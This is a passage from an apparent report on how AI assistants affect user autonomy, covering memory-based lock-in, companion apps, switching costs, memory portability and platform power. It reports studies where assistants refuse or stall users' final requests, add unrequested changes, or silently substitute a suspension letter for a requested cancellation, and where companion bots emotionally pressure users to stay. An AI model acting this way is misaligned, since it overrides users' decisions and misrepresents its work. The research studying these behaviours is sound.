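| Share of the reading highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| AI suggestions accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Share of the final essay that was unedited AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Sense of autonomy (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Choosing the passages an essay was built from did not seem to make people feel closer to it. They marked nearly half of what they read, apparently to give the AI more material, and then let it do most of the writing. They were about as satisfied with the experience as the other group, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have missed the difference.

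The study is small, and personalisation was not the only difference between its groups. People in the highlights group knew that the AI could use only what they marked, which gave them a reason to highlight for the AI rather than for themselves. Qin and colleagues also describe GhostWriter, an earlier tool that learns an author's style and lets them adjust it, which gave writers a stronger sense of ownership. The effect may depend on whether personalisation gives people more control over the text or just makes the suggestions easier to accept.

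### When the assistant holds users to their past

An assistant's memory can also make it harder for someone to change their mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's picture of a user, built up over earlier exchanges, overrides what the user asks for now, without the user's agreement. In sycophancy, by contrast, the assistant gives too much weight to what the user says at the moment.

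Yang collected 118 public reports about assistants, companion apps and role-play systems. In one, a user asked for a "final" image prompt, and the assistant refused, listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, and accused them of procrastinating. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant never to write complete code, and was delighted when it later refused a request for some. Unlike the first user, the programmer had set the rule, as had the borrower who asked not to discuss loans after ten at night.

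Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. Each spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee. The executive then asked for a letter that contradicted the position they had reached, such as an offer to take the employee back. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang retested five of the models without the earlier discussion, they wrote every letter.

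Even when the models wrote a letter, they did not always follow the instruction. Of the 197 letters they supplied, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In a second scenario, a company founder decided against selling shares to the public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies properly told the board of the decision, while 36 contained an email announcing a pause or delay instead.

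In a third study, Yang had 360 Americans imagine investing $10,000 in a new company and write a letter with an assistant to attract other investors. When the main investor pulled out most of its money, the participants decided to withdraw too and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and participants could approve the letter, request changes or hold it back.

| How the assistant responded | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment | Sent nothing |
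|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Reopened the decision, citing their own earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Reopened the decision without citing their history | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Openly resisted, citing their history | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 12% | 75% | 13% |

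People given the suspension letter rated the assistant as no more likely to have questioned their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed. When the assistant openly challenged the decision, many people sent no letter, but every letter sent followed the sender's instruction. When the assistant also cited the person's earlier reason, this had no detectable additional effect.

It is less clear how many people sent the suspension letter against their will. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still wanted to cancel. But final answers also often differed from letters in the group whose assistant had obeyed, where 53 of 60 people sent a cancellation letter and only 34 said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Many participants seem to have been undecided, perhaps because no real money was involved.

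In the model tests, the executive gave no reason for changing course, and a good human assistant might also have asked about such a sudden reversal. A question lets the user repeat the instruction, but the user has to read an altered letter carefully to notice the change. Yang studied history within one conversation or scenario, and it is not yet known whether memories from months earlier have the same effect.

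### Emotional attachment in a randomised trial

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI tested how different styles of chatbot affect attachment (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

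Some results contradicted common expectations. For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice became less emotionally dependent than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own, though they also became slightly lonelier. These differences were small, and the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

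In Fang and colleagues' four-week study, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people, even after adjusting for how they had started. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led to the extra use rather than resulted from it. Average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain either change. The study also did not vary the chatbot's memory, and four weeks at about five minutes a day is very little compared with the use that worries people most.

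### Companion apps and the owner's power

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In the 2025 working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what these apps do when people try to leave. According to Yang's summary, they found that emotional appeals made when users say goodbye can keep them on the app for longer. Attachment clearly works against autonomy here, because the appeal uses people's feelings to keep them there after they have decided to stop.

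Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar accounts in 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely written by teenagers. One user said a character seemed upset whenever they mentioned going away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

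The teenagers also described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Several could talk to a chatbot when no friend, parent or therapist was available.

But the companies decided whether these relationships could continue and on what terms. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing the companion felt unbearable, and another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. After an update changed a character's personality, a user described the character as dead. One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and another said a companion recreated on a different service would not feel the same.

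The problem extends beyond companion apps. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the usual menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored it for people who paid. The company may have seen this as a routine replacement followed by a concession to its customers, but attached users now needed a subscription to continue the relationship.

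Namvarpour and colleagues can't say how common such experiences are, because they searched for posts about attachment and overuse. They also could not verify anyone's age or story. The posts are better evidence of how the owner's power works, because the owner can change the model, its memory or the price for any user, however many are attached to it.

### When it is reasonable to defer

People rely on doctors, lawyers and wise friends without anyone calling them disempowered. An assistant may know far more about loans than the borrower, and choosing to follow a better-informed adviser is an autonomous decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't necessarily a problem, and suggest that the high approval ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer.

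Delegating a judgement to an assistant is reasonable only if the user has grounds for thinking it is good at that kind of question. Skill at comparing interest rates is weak evidence of skill at judging a marriage from one spouse's account. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. One found that people readily followed the assistant's personal advice.

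The user would also have to know what the assistant is working towards, including whether its training rewarded approval or return visits and whether anyone has paid to affect the answer. They would need to know which facts about them it is using, since advice that suited them last year may be bad now. And they should be able to recognise when a question depends on their own values. An assistant can explain what tends to happen when siblings stop speaking, but it can't determine how much the borrower should care about this sister.

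Patients rarely know this much about their doctors, but they can still defer to them because doctors study ethics and answer to professional bodies and courts. An assistant's user has fewer such protections, and accepting the terms of service doesn't make up for this. Manzini and colleagues point out that valid consent requires adequate information, and that people who start using a general-purpose assistant can't foresee everything it will come to do for them.

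Personal experience can partly make up for this. A borrower who has checked the assistant's loan comparisons against the lenders' own figures several times has fair reason to trust the next one. Experience is a much poorer guide on personal matters, because people never see how the other choice would have turned out, and those who have adopted a false belief may be especially pleased with the advice.

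Even well-founded trust in an assistant can become outdated without warning. Someone who had carefully tested ChatGPT's judgement until 23 April 2025 would have been taking advice from a noticeably more flattering model two days later. Human advisers seldom change character that fast, and almost never for every client at once.

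## What it costs a user to switch assistants

A user who dislikes an update or a new kind of advertisement can move to another assistant. How much this restrains the platform owner depends on the switching cost, everything the user loses or must redo by moving. According to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), the standard accounts of switching costs, by the economists Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell, hold that these costs weaken competition and entrench established firms.

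A firm can treat its existing customers somewhat worse than a rival would, as long as the difference is too small to justify the trouble and expense of leaving. Because new customers will be profitable later, firms also compete hard for them, often with free or very cheap introductory offers. Customers may therefore get a good deal at first and a worse one later. Free assistants fit this pattern, but a company that planned to make its money from advertising would also offer its assistant for free.

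### What a user leaves behind

The most obvious loss is the assistant's memory of the user. The borrower would have to tell a new assistant about the debts, the divorce and the rule against discussing loans after ten at night, and correct its replies until they were suitable. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, one participant said Claude "would just think I'm a weirdo", whereas Gemini already had information about their love of birds. The participant stayed with Gemini for hobbies because teaching another model would take too much effort.

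A user who switches also has to link email and calendar accounts again, and an app that runs inside ChatGPT may not exist elsewhere. Some users are also attached to a particular assistant. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that leaving is psychologically difficult when the history includes intimate disclosures and difficult relationships. Copying the facts to a rival would not necessarily remove that difficulty.

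Users may also welcome losing their history. Dorri and Zwick point out that people rely on one another to forget, and that forgetting makes it easier to forgive and change. Someone whose assistant still treats them as newly divorced might prefer one that has no record of the marriage.

There is little direct evidence of how large these costs are. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) suggests measuring the productivity users lose when they switch, the time a new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one, and whether memory makes users more likely to stay.

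### When switching pays

Suppose a rival assistant is worth $5 a month more to the borrower, but re-teaching it would take $40 worth of time and trouble. The borrower would recover that $40 after eight months, so they switch if they expect to use the new assistant for 12 months and gain $60, but stay if they expect to use it for only 6 months and gain $30.

If the borrower could carry over three quarters of the memory, the cost would fall to $10. They would recover it in two months and would switch in both cases.

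The same sum shows how much worse the current owner can make the service before a user gains by leaving. If an equally good rival exists, leaving costs C and the user looks T months ahead, the limit is C/T a month. With a cost of $40 and a horizon of a year, that is about $3.33 a month. If most of the memory is portable, the cost falls to about $10 and the limit to 83 cents a month. The owner could make the service worse by raising the price, showing more advertisements or giving advice that favours a sponsor.

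The more a user adds to an assistant's memory, the more its owner can probably worsen the service before that user leaves. An owner that personalises its service could also make it worse only for the users who would lose most by leaving, which a firm selling everyone the same product can't do. There is no public evidence that any of these companies does this.

The borrower in the example knows how good the rival is, but real users often have to guess. Zou found that 41 per cent of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Part of that gap must be because people who trust Claude are more likely to start using it. But some people may also stay with their current assistant because they underrate one they have never tried.

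### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

Multihoming, the regular use of more than one assistant, makes switching easier. The user can compare the assistants directly, and the second one already has some information about the user. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* and found that 82.4 per cent of 170 people had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. They conclude that switching costs are negligible.

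That conclusion is too strong. Participants were recruited largely through online technology communities, and about four in five of those who gave their details used AI every day. Using two assistants within six months also doesn't show that someone could easily give up either of them.

In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the past month, and weighted the results to match the ages and education of American AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent relied on more than one, using different assistants for different tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2 per cent, Gemini for 25.4 per cent and Claude for 7.0 per cent. Zou works for Profound, an AI marketing company, and so has a professional interest in which assistants people use.

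The other 57 per cent would not necessarily find it hard to switch. Gemini's main users were the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants (38 per cent), yet they gave switching costs the lowest rating as a reason for their choice (2.9 out of 5). Many of them may stay out of habit, or because Gemini is good enough. Someone who uses two assistants can still find it hard to leave either. A programmer who writes code with Claude and discusses their marriage with ChatGPT could probably change coding assistants easily, but would find it much harder to move the conversations about their marriage.

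Software developers seem to switch more freely. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines OpenRouter, a service that lets apps use models from many companies. Use of a new model typically jumped and then levelled off within weeks, and four popular apps each divided their work among several models. Developers can keep their instructions and their customers' data in their own software, so they can change models without losing either. On a closed platform, the company that supplies the model also holds the assistant's memory of the user. However, developers who choose OpenRouter are presumably keener than most to keep their options open.

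### What users would pay to avoid

Zou also showed each person six pairs of hypothetical subscription plans and asked them to choose between the plans in each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then calculated what change in price would offset each feature.

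| Protection | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive. The value of unsponsored answers was nearly the same for both.

These figures suggest when competition would restrain an assistant's owner. Putting sponsored content into answers would cost the average user $6.46 a month, well above the $3.33 in the example. If an equally good rival had no sponsored content, a user looking a year ahead would switch, because the $77.52 gain would exceed the $40 cost of switching. A user looking only six months ahead would stay, because the gain would be $38.76, just short of that cost.

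People may be less willing to pay real money than their choices between hypothetical plans suggest. They also have to notice the change before they can respond to it. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60 per cent did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations.

### What import tools carry

In March 2026 Google launched two tools for people moving to Gemini. The first, described in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), is a prompt that the user pastes into their old assistant. The old assistant writes a summary of the information it has about them, and the user pastes that into Gemini. The second tool lets the user upload their old chats as a ZIP file. Android Authority notes that Gemini has no direct link to the other services, so people have to export everything by hand.

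Users moving to Gemini from another AI platform can upload up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and an upload may take a day to process, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The import tools work only for adults with personal accounts, and are not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Anthropic's tool for moving to Claude uses a similar prompt, which asks the old assistant to list every memory and to keep the user's own words where possible. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises an import "in under a minute", but the company's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and says that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

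| What the user has built up | Moving to Gemini | Moving to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and preferences | Pasted summary | Pasted list, which Claude turns into separate entries |
| Past chats | ZIP file | Not part of the memory import |
| Links to email, calendars and other apps | Not included; the user sets them up again | Not included; the user sets them up again |
| Conclusions the old assistant doesn't disclose | Lost, unless Gemini can infer them from the chats | Lost |
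| The old model's manner | Lost, though the user can describe it | Lost, though the user can describe it |

If the borrower switched to Gemini, the information about their debts and dislike of paperwork would probably transfer. A switch to Claude might lose the information about their divorce. What transfers depends heavily on how completely the old assistant lists what it has stored, and the user has no independent record to check that list against.

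The old assistant's mistakes can also carry over to the new one. If the old assistant had wrongly inferred that the borrower was bad with money, the new one might treat this as fact. Gaertner objects that nobody wrote the sample summary in Google's demonstration, but the user can read the text and correct the profile before pasting it.

Exporting a memory also leaves the original in place, so two companies hold the information until the user deletes the old copy. Google saves imported chats with the rest of the user's activity, which it uses to train its models. Someone who moved to Gemini for better privacy could therefore give Google several years of conversations with a competitor's assistant.

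### Whether a new model can use old notes

Even a complete copy of an assistant's memories may be less useful to a different model. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with 48 invented histories, each with 160 questions about facts and how they had changed. A small Llama model and a small Qwen model each turned the histories into memories, then answered questions with its own memories and with the other's.

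Records in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", worked equally well whichever model had written them, but ordinary written notes did not. Llama's accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points when it inherited Qwen's notes, while Qwen's fell by 13.28 points when it inherited Llama's, probably because Qwen wrote fuller notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5 per cent for Llama's.

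Information the models dropped when they first wrote the notes accounted for about 80 per cent of the accuracy missing from them. When Goyal and Ray had a model repair inherited notes without the original history, it never recovered 90 per cent of the performance the new model would have had with its own notes. With the original history, it recovered that much in 34 of 48 cases in one of the two directions.

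Goyal and Ray used small models and artificial histories, and did not test the import tools themselves. Still, the results suggest that a user who wants continuity should move the chats as well as the summary, because the new assistant can then look up what the summary left out. They also cast doubt on the assumption that three quarters of the value can move. The share could be higher or lower depending on the two assistants, and nobody has measured it for commercial ones.

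### Whether agents will make leaving easy

Dorri and Zwick predict that assistants' memory will raise switching costs and concentrate the market, unless users can take their histories elsewhere. Their argument rests on "memory power asymmetry", which they define as an imbalance that arises when one side can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history of a relationship far better than the other. As people rely on an assistant to remember more for them, they become more dependent on it, while the company can easily do without them.

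Brcic goes further and calls AI memory the most powerful form of lock-in so far, arguing that its value to the user grows faster than the memory does. Neither paper measures this. Memory may well have diminishing returns instead, since knowing about a nut allergy improves hundreds of recipes, but the thousandth fact about a person will rarely matter. If so, a user could rebuild most of the value fairly quickly with a new assistant.

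In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) instead expect AI agents to make "supplier multi-homing and migration cheap" on online marketplaces. A landlord's agent could copy listings to several sites, keep the calendars consistent and answer routine messages. A customer's agent could search all the sites at once, so the largest marketplace would lose much of its advantage.

An agent could save the borrower some work in the same way, by requesting exports, reformatting notes and reconnecting accounts. But it could not recover information that the old owner refuses to release. The agent also needs its own memory to represent the borrower well. If one company holds that memory, the borrower can move freely between lenders and still find it hard to leave the agent. Catalini and colleagues' prediction is about marketplaces, so it is compatible with stronger lock-in to assistants.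 They also argue that private context will be one of a company's most durable advantages.

Users could switch more easily if they held the assistant's memory themselves. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a store of personal context that the user governs and shares selectively with different tools. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges the objection that most people will not make the effort, but argues that such barriers are temporary. It gives the example of moving photos between devices, which once required a cable and now happens automatically. The example is only partly reassuring, because much of that syncing runs through services owned by companies such as Apple and Google, and a large photo library gives users a good reason not to leave them.

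### How portability could reduce the supply of good memory

Chen, Qin and Lin argue in *Beyond Provenance* (2026) that portability can widen access to memory now but reduce the amount of good memory available later. In their mathematical model, copying a memory costs nothing, but the memory goes out of date unless the user keeps correcting it and the platform keeps improving the software. Each additional company that uses the memory may bring in revenue but also exposes the user to harm, such as a seller exploiting what it knows about them. This harm increases with the memory's accuracy, so the user has less reason to correct it as more companies gain access.

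In a simple version, the platform keeps all the revenue, and the amount of fresh memory produced in each period is a(u − hn) + b·n(1 − n). Here n is the share of possible buyers who use the memory, u is the value of an accurate memory to the user, and h is the harm from each use. The productivity terms are a for the user's corrections and b for the platform's engineering. The platform's revenue is n(1 − n), which peaks when half the possible buyers are served, because reaching more of them requires a lower price.

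Suppose a and b are both 1, u is 0.5 and h is 0.4. If 30 per cent of buyers use the memory, the user contributes 0.38 and the platform 0.21, for a total of 0.59. If portability doubles the share to 60 per cent, the user contributes 0.26 and the platform 0.24, for a total of 0.50. The stock of up-to-date memory eventually settles about 15 per cent lower, even though twice as many buyers have access to it.

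This does not always happen. In this version, wider access reduces the stock when ah is greater than b(1 − 2n). While fewer than half the buyers have access, the platform's extra incentive can outweigh the user's lost one, and the stock can grow. Once half have access, any harm to the user is enough for wider access to shrink the stock.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- everyone knows where a memory came from and how others use it;
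- the user and the platform can't write a contract that specifies each other's effort;
- harm rises in proportion to both accuracy and the number of uses;
- the costs of effort and the demand from buyers follow simple mathematical forms;
- the parties can settle their rights in advance and compensate one another with money.

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated economy, without data from real users. Many real users don't know what companies do with their conversations, so they would not react as the model requires. They would keep correcting an assistant's mistakes even as their own risk grew.

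The model also fits a market in which companies license people's memories better than it fits a user switching assistants. A borrower who moves their memory from ChatGPT to Claude and deletes the old copy does not increase the number of companies using it. The model holds the value of an accurate memory fixed, but portability could raise that value, because people have more reason to correct a profile they can take to their next assistant.

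Chen and colleagues use the same model to compare platform ownership with user ownership of memories whose only value to either side comes from licensing. If the platform owns everything, the user gains nothing from keeping the memory accurate, and if the user owns everything, the platform has no reason to improve it. User ownership is better for society when a(1 − h)⁴ > b(1 − 2h), where a is the productivity of the user's corrections and b is the productivity of the platform's engineering. When h is 0.2, a must be at least about 1.5 times b for user ownership to be better. When h is 0.5 or more, user ownership is always better.

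When the two sides are about equally productive, giving each a continuing share of the revenue works better than sole ownership by either. A single payment to the user doesn't help, because once paid, the user has no further reason to keep the memory up to date.

In the model, a platform owner never gains by making memory portable, because portability mainly helps users leave. Companies have been somewhat more open than the model predicts. ChatGPT lets people download their chats, and Anthropic explains how to export memories from Claude. Google and Anthropic also offer import tools, but they built those to attract other companies' users.

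## How influence concentrates in a few platform owners

If users rarely switch assistants, any bias in an assistant's advice, accidental or deliberate, reaches the same large group of people for years. When two or three assistants advise most of a country, a slight bias towards borrowing pushes millions of people in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of thousands of separate advisers would largely cancel out.

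### Why many advisers differ from one

Suppose each assistant's advice on some question has a bias that is equally likely to point either way, with a typical size (standard deviation) of s. The population's average bias is the average of the assistants' biases, weighted by market share. If the biases are independent, the typical size of that average is s times the square root of the sum of the squared market shares.

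In Zou's American survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2 per cent of users, Gemini for 25.4 per cent and Claude for 7.0 per cent. The squares of these shares are about 0.339, 0.065 and 0.005, and the remaining assistants add very little, so the sum is about 0.41. The typical bias of the average advice is s times the square root of this sum, or 0.64s, the same as if there were 2.4 equally popular assistants. With eight equally popular assistants, it would be 0.35s.

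With more assistants, different borrowers get advice that is wrong in different ways, so they can notice the disagreement, and no single error affects most of the loan market. But a borrower who consults a single assistant gets no better advice than before, since its typical bias is still s.

This is only an illustration, which assumes that every assistant has the same typical bias, that each person uses one assistant and that everyone follows the advice equally. It also assumes that the assistants' biases are independent, which is the most doubtful assumption because companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If the correlation between any two assistants' biases were 0.5, the result would be 0.84s with today's shares and 0.75s with eight equal assistants, so splitting up the market would help much less.

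The calculation also assumes bias is accidental, but an owner could introduce it deliberately. If the owner of an assistant with a 58 per cent share shifted its advice by one point, the population's average would move by 0.58 points, compared with 0.125 points if one of eight equal owners did the same.

### What an owner can change

Platform owners control an assistant most directly through post-training and through system-wide instructions, which are text that the software adds to every conversation. In one large experiment, post-training changed persuasiveness about eight times as much as personal data did. Owners can change the instructions without any new training, and the change can take effect almost immediately.

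On 14 May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X without authorisation, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

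If xAI's account is right, one person broke the company's rules and changed what a widely used assistant told everyone. Nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and they may have persuaded very few people because they were so out of place.

An owner can also choose which sources its assistant relies on. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

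The choice of sellers matters more when an assistant does the shopping. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect platform owners to favour their own products, or those of companies that advertise or share revenue with them. They also say that people who leave their shopping to an assistant have less opportunity to compare products themselves.

Owners also have power over the outside companies whose products their assistants use. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models a platform that can raise its fees or send developers fewer customers after they have built something for it. Developers who expect this invest less, so some useful products never appear. But Xie also notes that a platform can have good reasons to change its terms, such as a tool becoming unsafe, and a promise never to change them would prevent those changes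 too.

Defaults influence which assistant people use. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon's new shopping assistant answers by default when people type in the search bar, whereas they had to click an icon to use the previous one. On phones, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the American antitrust case against Google. Users can change this default, but the size of the payment suggests that most don't.

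### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Owners can also refuse to connect rivals to a service that people already use. In 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp, which stopped other AI companies from offering their assistants there and left only Meta's own. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation, and Meta offered to let rivals back for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

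On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that Meta had five working days to comply. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI, but a fee that OpenAI can easily afford could still keep out a small company.

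The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fees had restored meaningful access. ChatGPT gained most of its users through its own website and app, which supports Meta's point that a rival can succeed without WhatsApp. But ChatGPT had a long head start, and a new assistant might need WhatsApp much more. The order is temporary, applies only in Europe and does not settle whether Meta broke the law.

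### Shopping agents on Amazon

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity chose not to have Comet signal to websites when the assistant was active, though such a signal would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from Amazon's store during the case, but an appeal soon put the order on hold.

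A federal appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. Its opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), treats the assistant as a tool and concludes that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for customers to use the assistant. It limited its ruling to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

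Amazon then turned to its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. The next day Amazon filed a revised complaint against Perplexity, now based on contract law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

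Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse uses passwords from secure storage and cannot see them. Amazon also argues that an agent should respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But Amazon's own agent buys from other shops' websites, and The Information reports that Amazon leaves it to those shops to opt out.

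Advertising gives Amazon another reason to keep agents out. It sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025, according to The Daily Upside, and an agent looking for the best deal can ignore all of it. RetailWire quotes Perplexity's claim that protecting this revenue is the real reason for the lawsuit, and Amazon's complaint that it has to filter out automated visits because advertisers pay only for views by people. Both companies may be right, since agents could reduce Amazon's advertising revenue and make views harder to count accurately.

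### Why slanted advice is hard to detect

Grok's odd replies were easy to notice because they appeared in public and had nothing to do with the questions, but ChatGPT and Gemini give most of their advice in private. If an assistant recommends an expensive loan, the borrower can't tell whether the cause was their profile, chance or a deal with the lender.

Asking an assistant the same question many times can reveal a slant that affects everyone. Suppose the assistant recommended a certain lender in 20 per cent of its replies, and a change raised this to 25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need a manageable number of replies, about 1,100 from before the change and 1,100 from after it.

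If the change affects only the 2 per cent of users whose profiles mention a dislike of paperwork, the overall rate rises from 20 to 20.1 per cent, and the researcher would need about 2.5 million replies from each period to detect it. About 1,100 would still be enough if all the test accounts had that entry in their profiles, but the researcher would have to guess which of thousands of possible entries to test.

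Finding a difference also doesn't show what caused it. The owner may have updated the model for other reasons, or the lender may have improved its loans. To identify the cause, the researcher would need records that a closed platform can keep private, including any agreement with the lender.

### Agents that represent only the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that people need "agent advocates", which represent only their user, as a lawyer should represent only the client. A "platform agent" instead serves the interests of the company that controls it. They say today's platforms deal with both sides of a transaction, profit from both and set the terms on which the two sides meet.

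Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm, because the large platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI. These agents would give a few companies control over more people, in more important matters and more kinds of activity. Kapoor and colleagues also expect an agent with intimate knowledge of its user to manipulate that person far more effectively than targeted advertising. The experiments on personalised persuasion have so far given this last prediction little support, although none has tested an agent with years of memory.

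An agent advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine several social media feeds into one, without advertisements, or create a group chat for people who use different messaging services. If the user wanted a loan, it could ask lenders' agents for their terms directly, so no platform would control the list of offers. Some service would still have to help borrowers and lenders find each other, but the agent could watch that service for unfair treatment and switch to another.

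The proposal depends on several things that don't yet exist on the necessary scale:

- capable open models that no platform controls, and affordable computing power to run them;
- credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent;
- shared protocols that let agents from different companies communicate;
- clearinghouses that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion;
- rules that stop platforms from blocking agents.

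Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge serious obstacles to building agent advocates. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. A company that starts by building agent advocates may later find platform agents more profitable, and many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have also often failed. They reply that agent advocates and platform agents are two ends of a spectrum, and that moving part of the way towards advocates would still help. This seems right for some steps. For example, an agent that keeps its user's data on their own device protects their privacy even if its loyalty is imperfect.

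### Whether agents will open closed platforms anyway

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues more optimistically that agents will open up closed platforms whether or not the owners agree. Its argument starts from the work needed to connect two services. Programs normally exchange data through an API, an interface built for software, and engineers have to write and maintain code that converts one service's format into the other's. A language model can work out that "surname" in one format means "last_name" in another and write the conversion code itself.

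If a platform offers no API, an agent can click through its website as a person would. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the best score rose from 8.87 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24 per cent. Marro and Torr conclude that an owner gains little by keeping its platform closed, because an agent can eventually do anything a person can do on a computer.

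But websites can block agents that are technically able to use them. The Information reports that many websites treated the browser agents released by OpenAI and Google as bots and blocked them, and that most companies have abandoned using browser agents for shopping. Marro and Torr describe a defence that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense.

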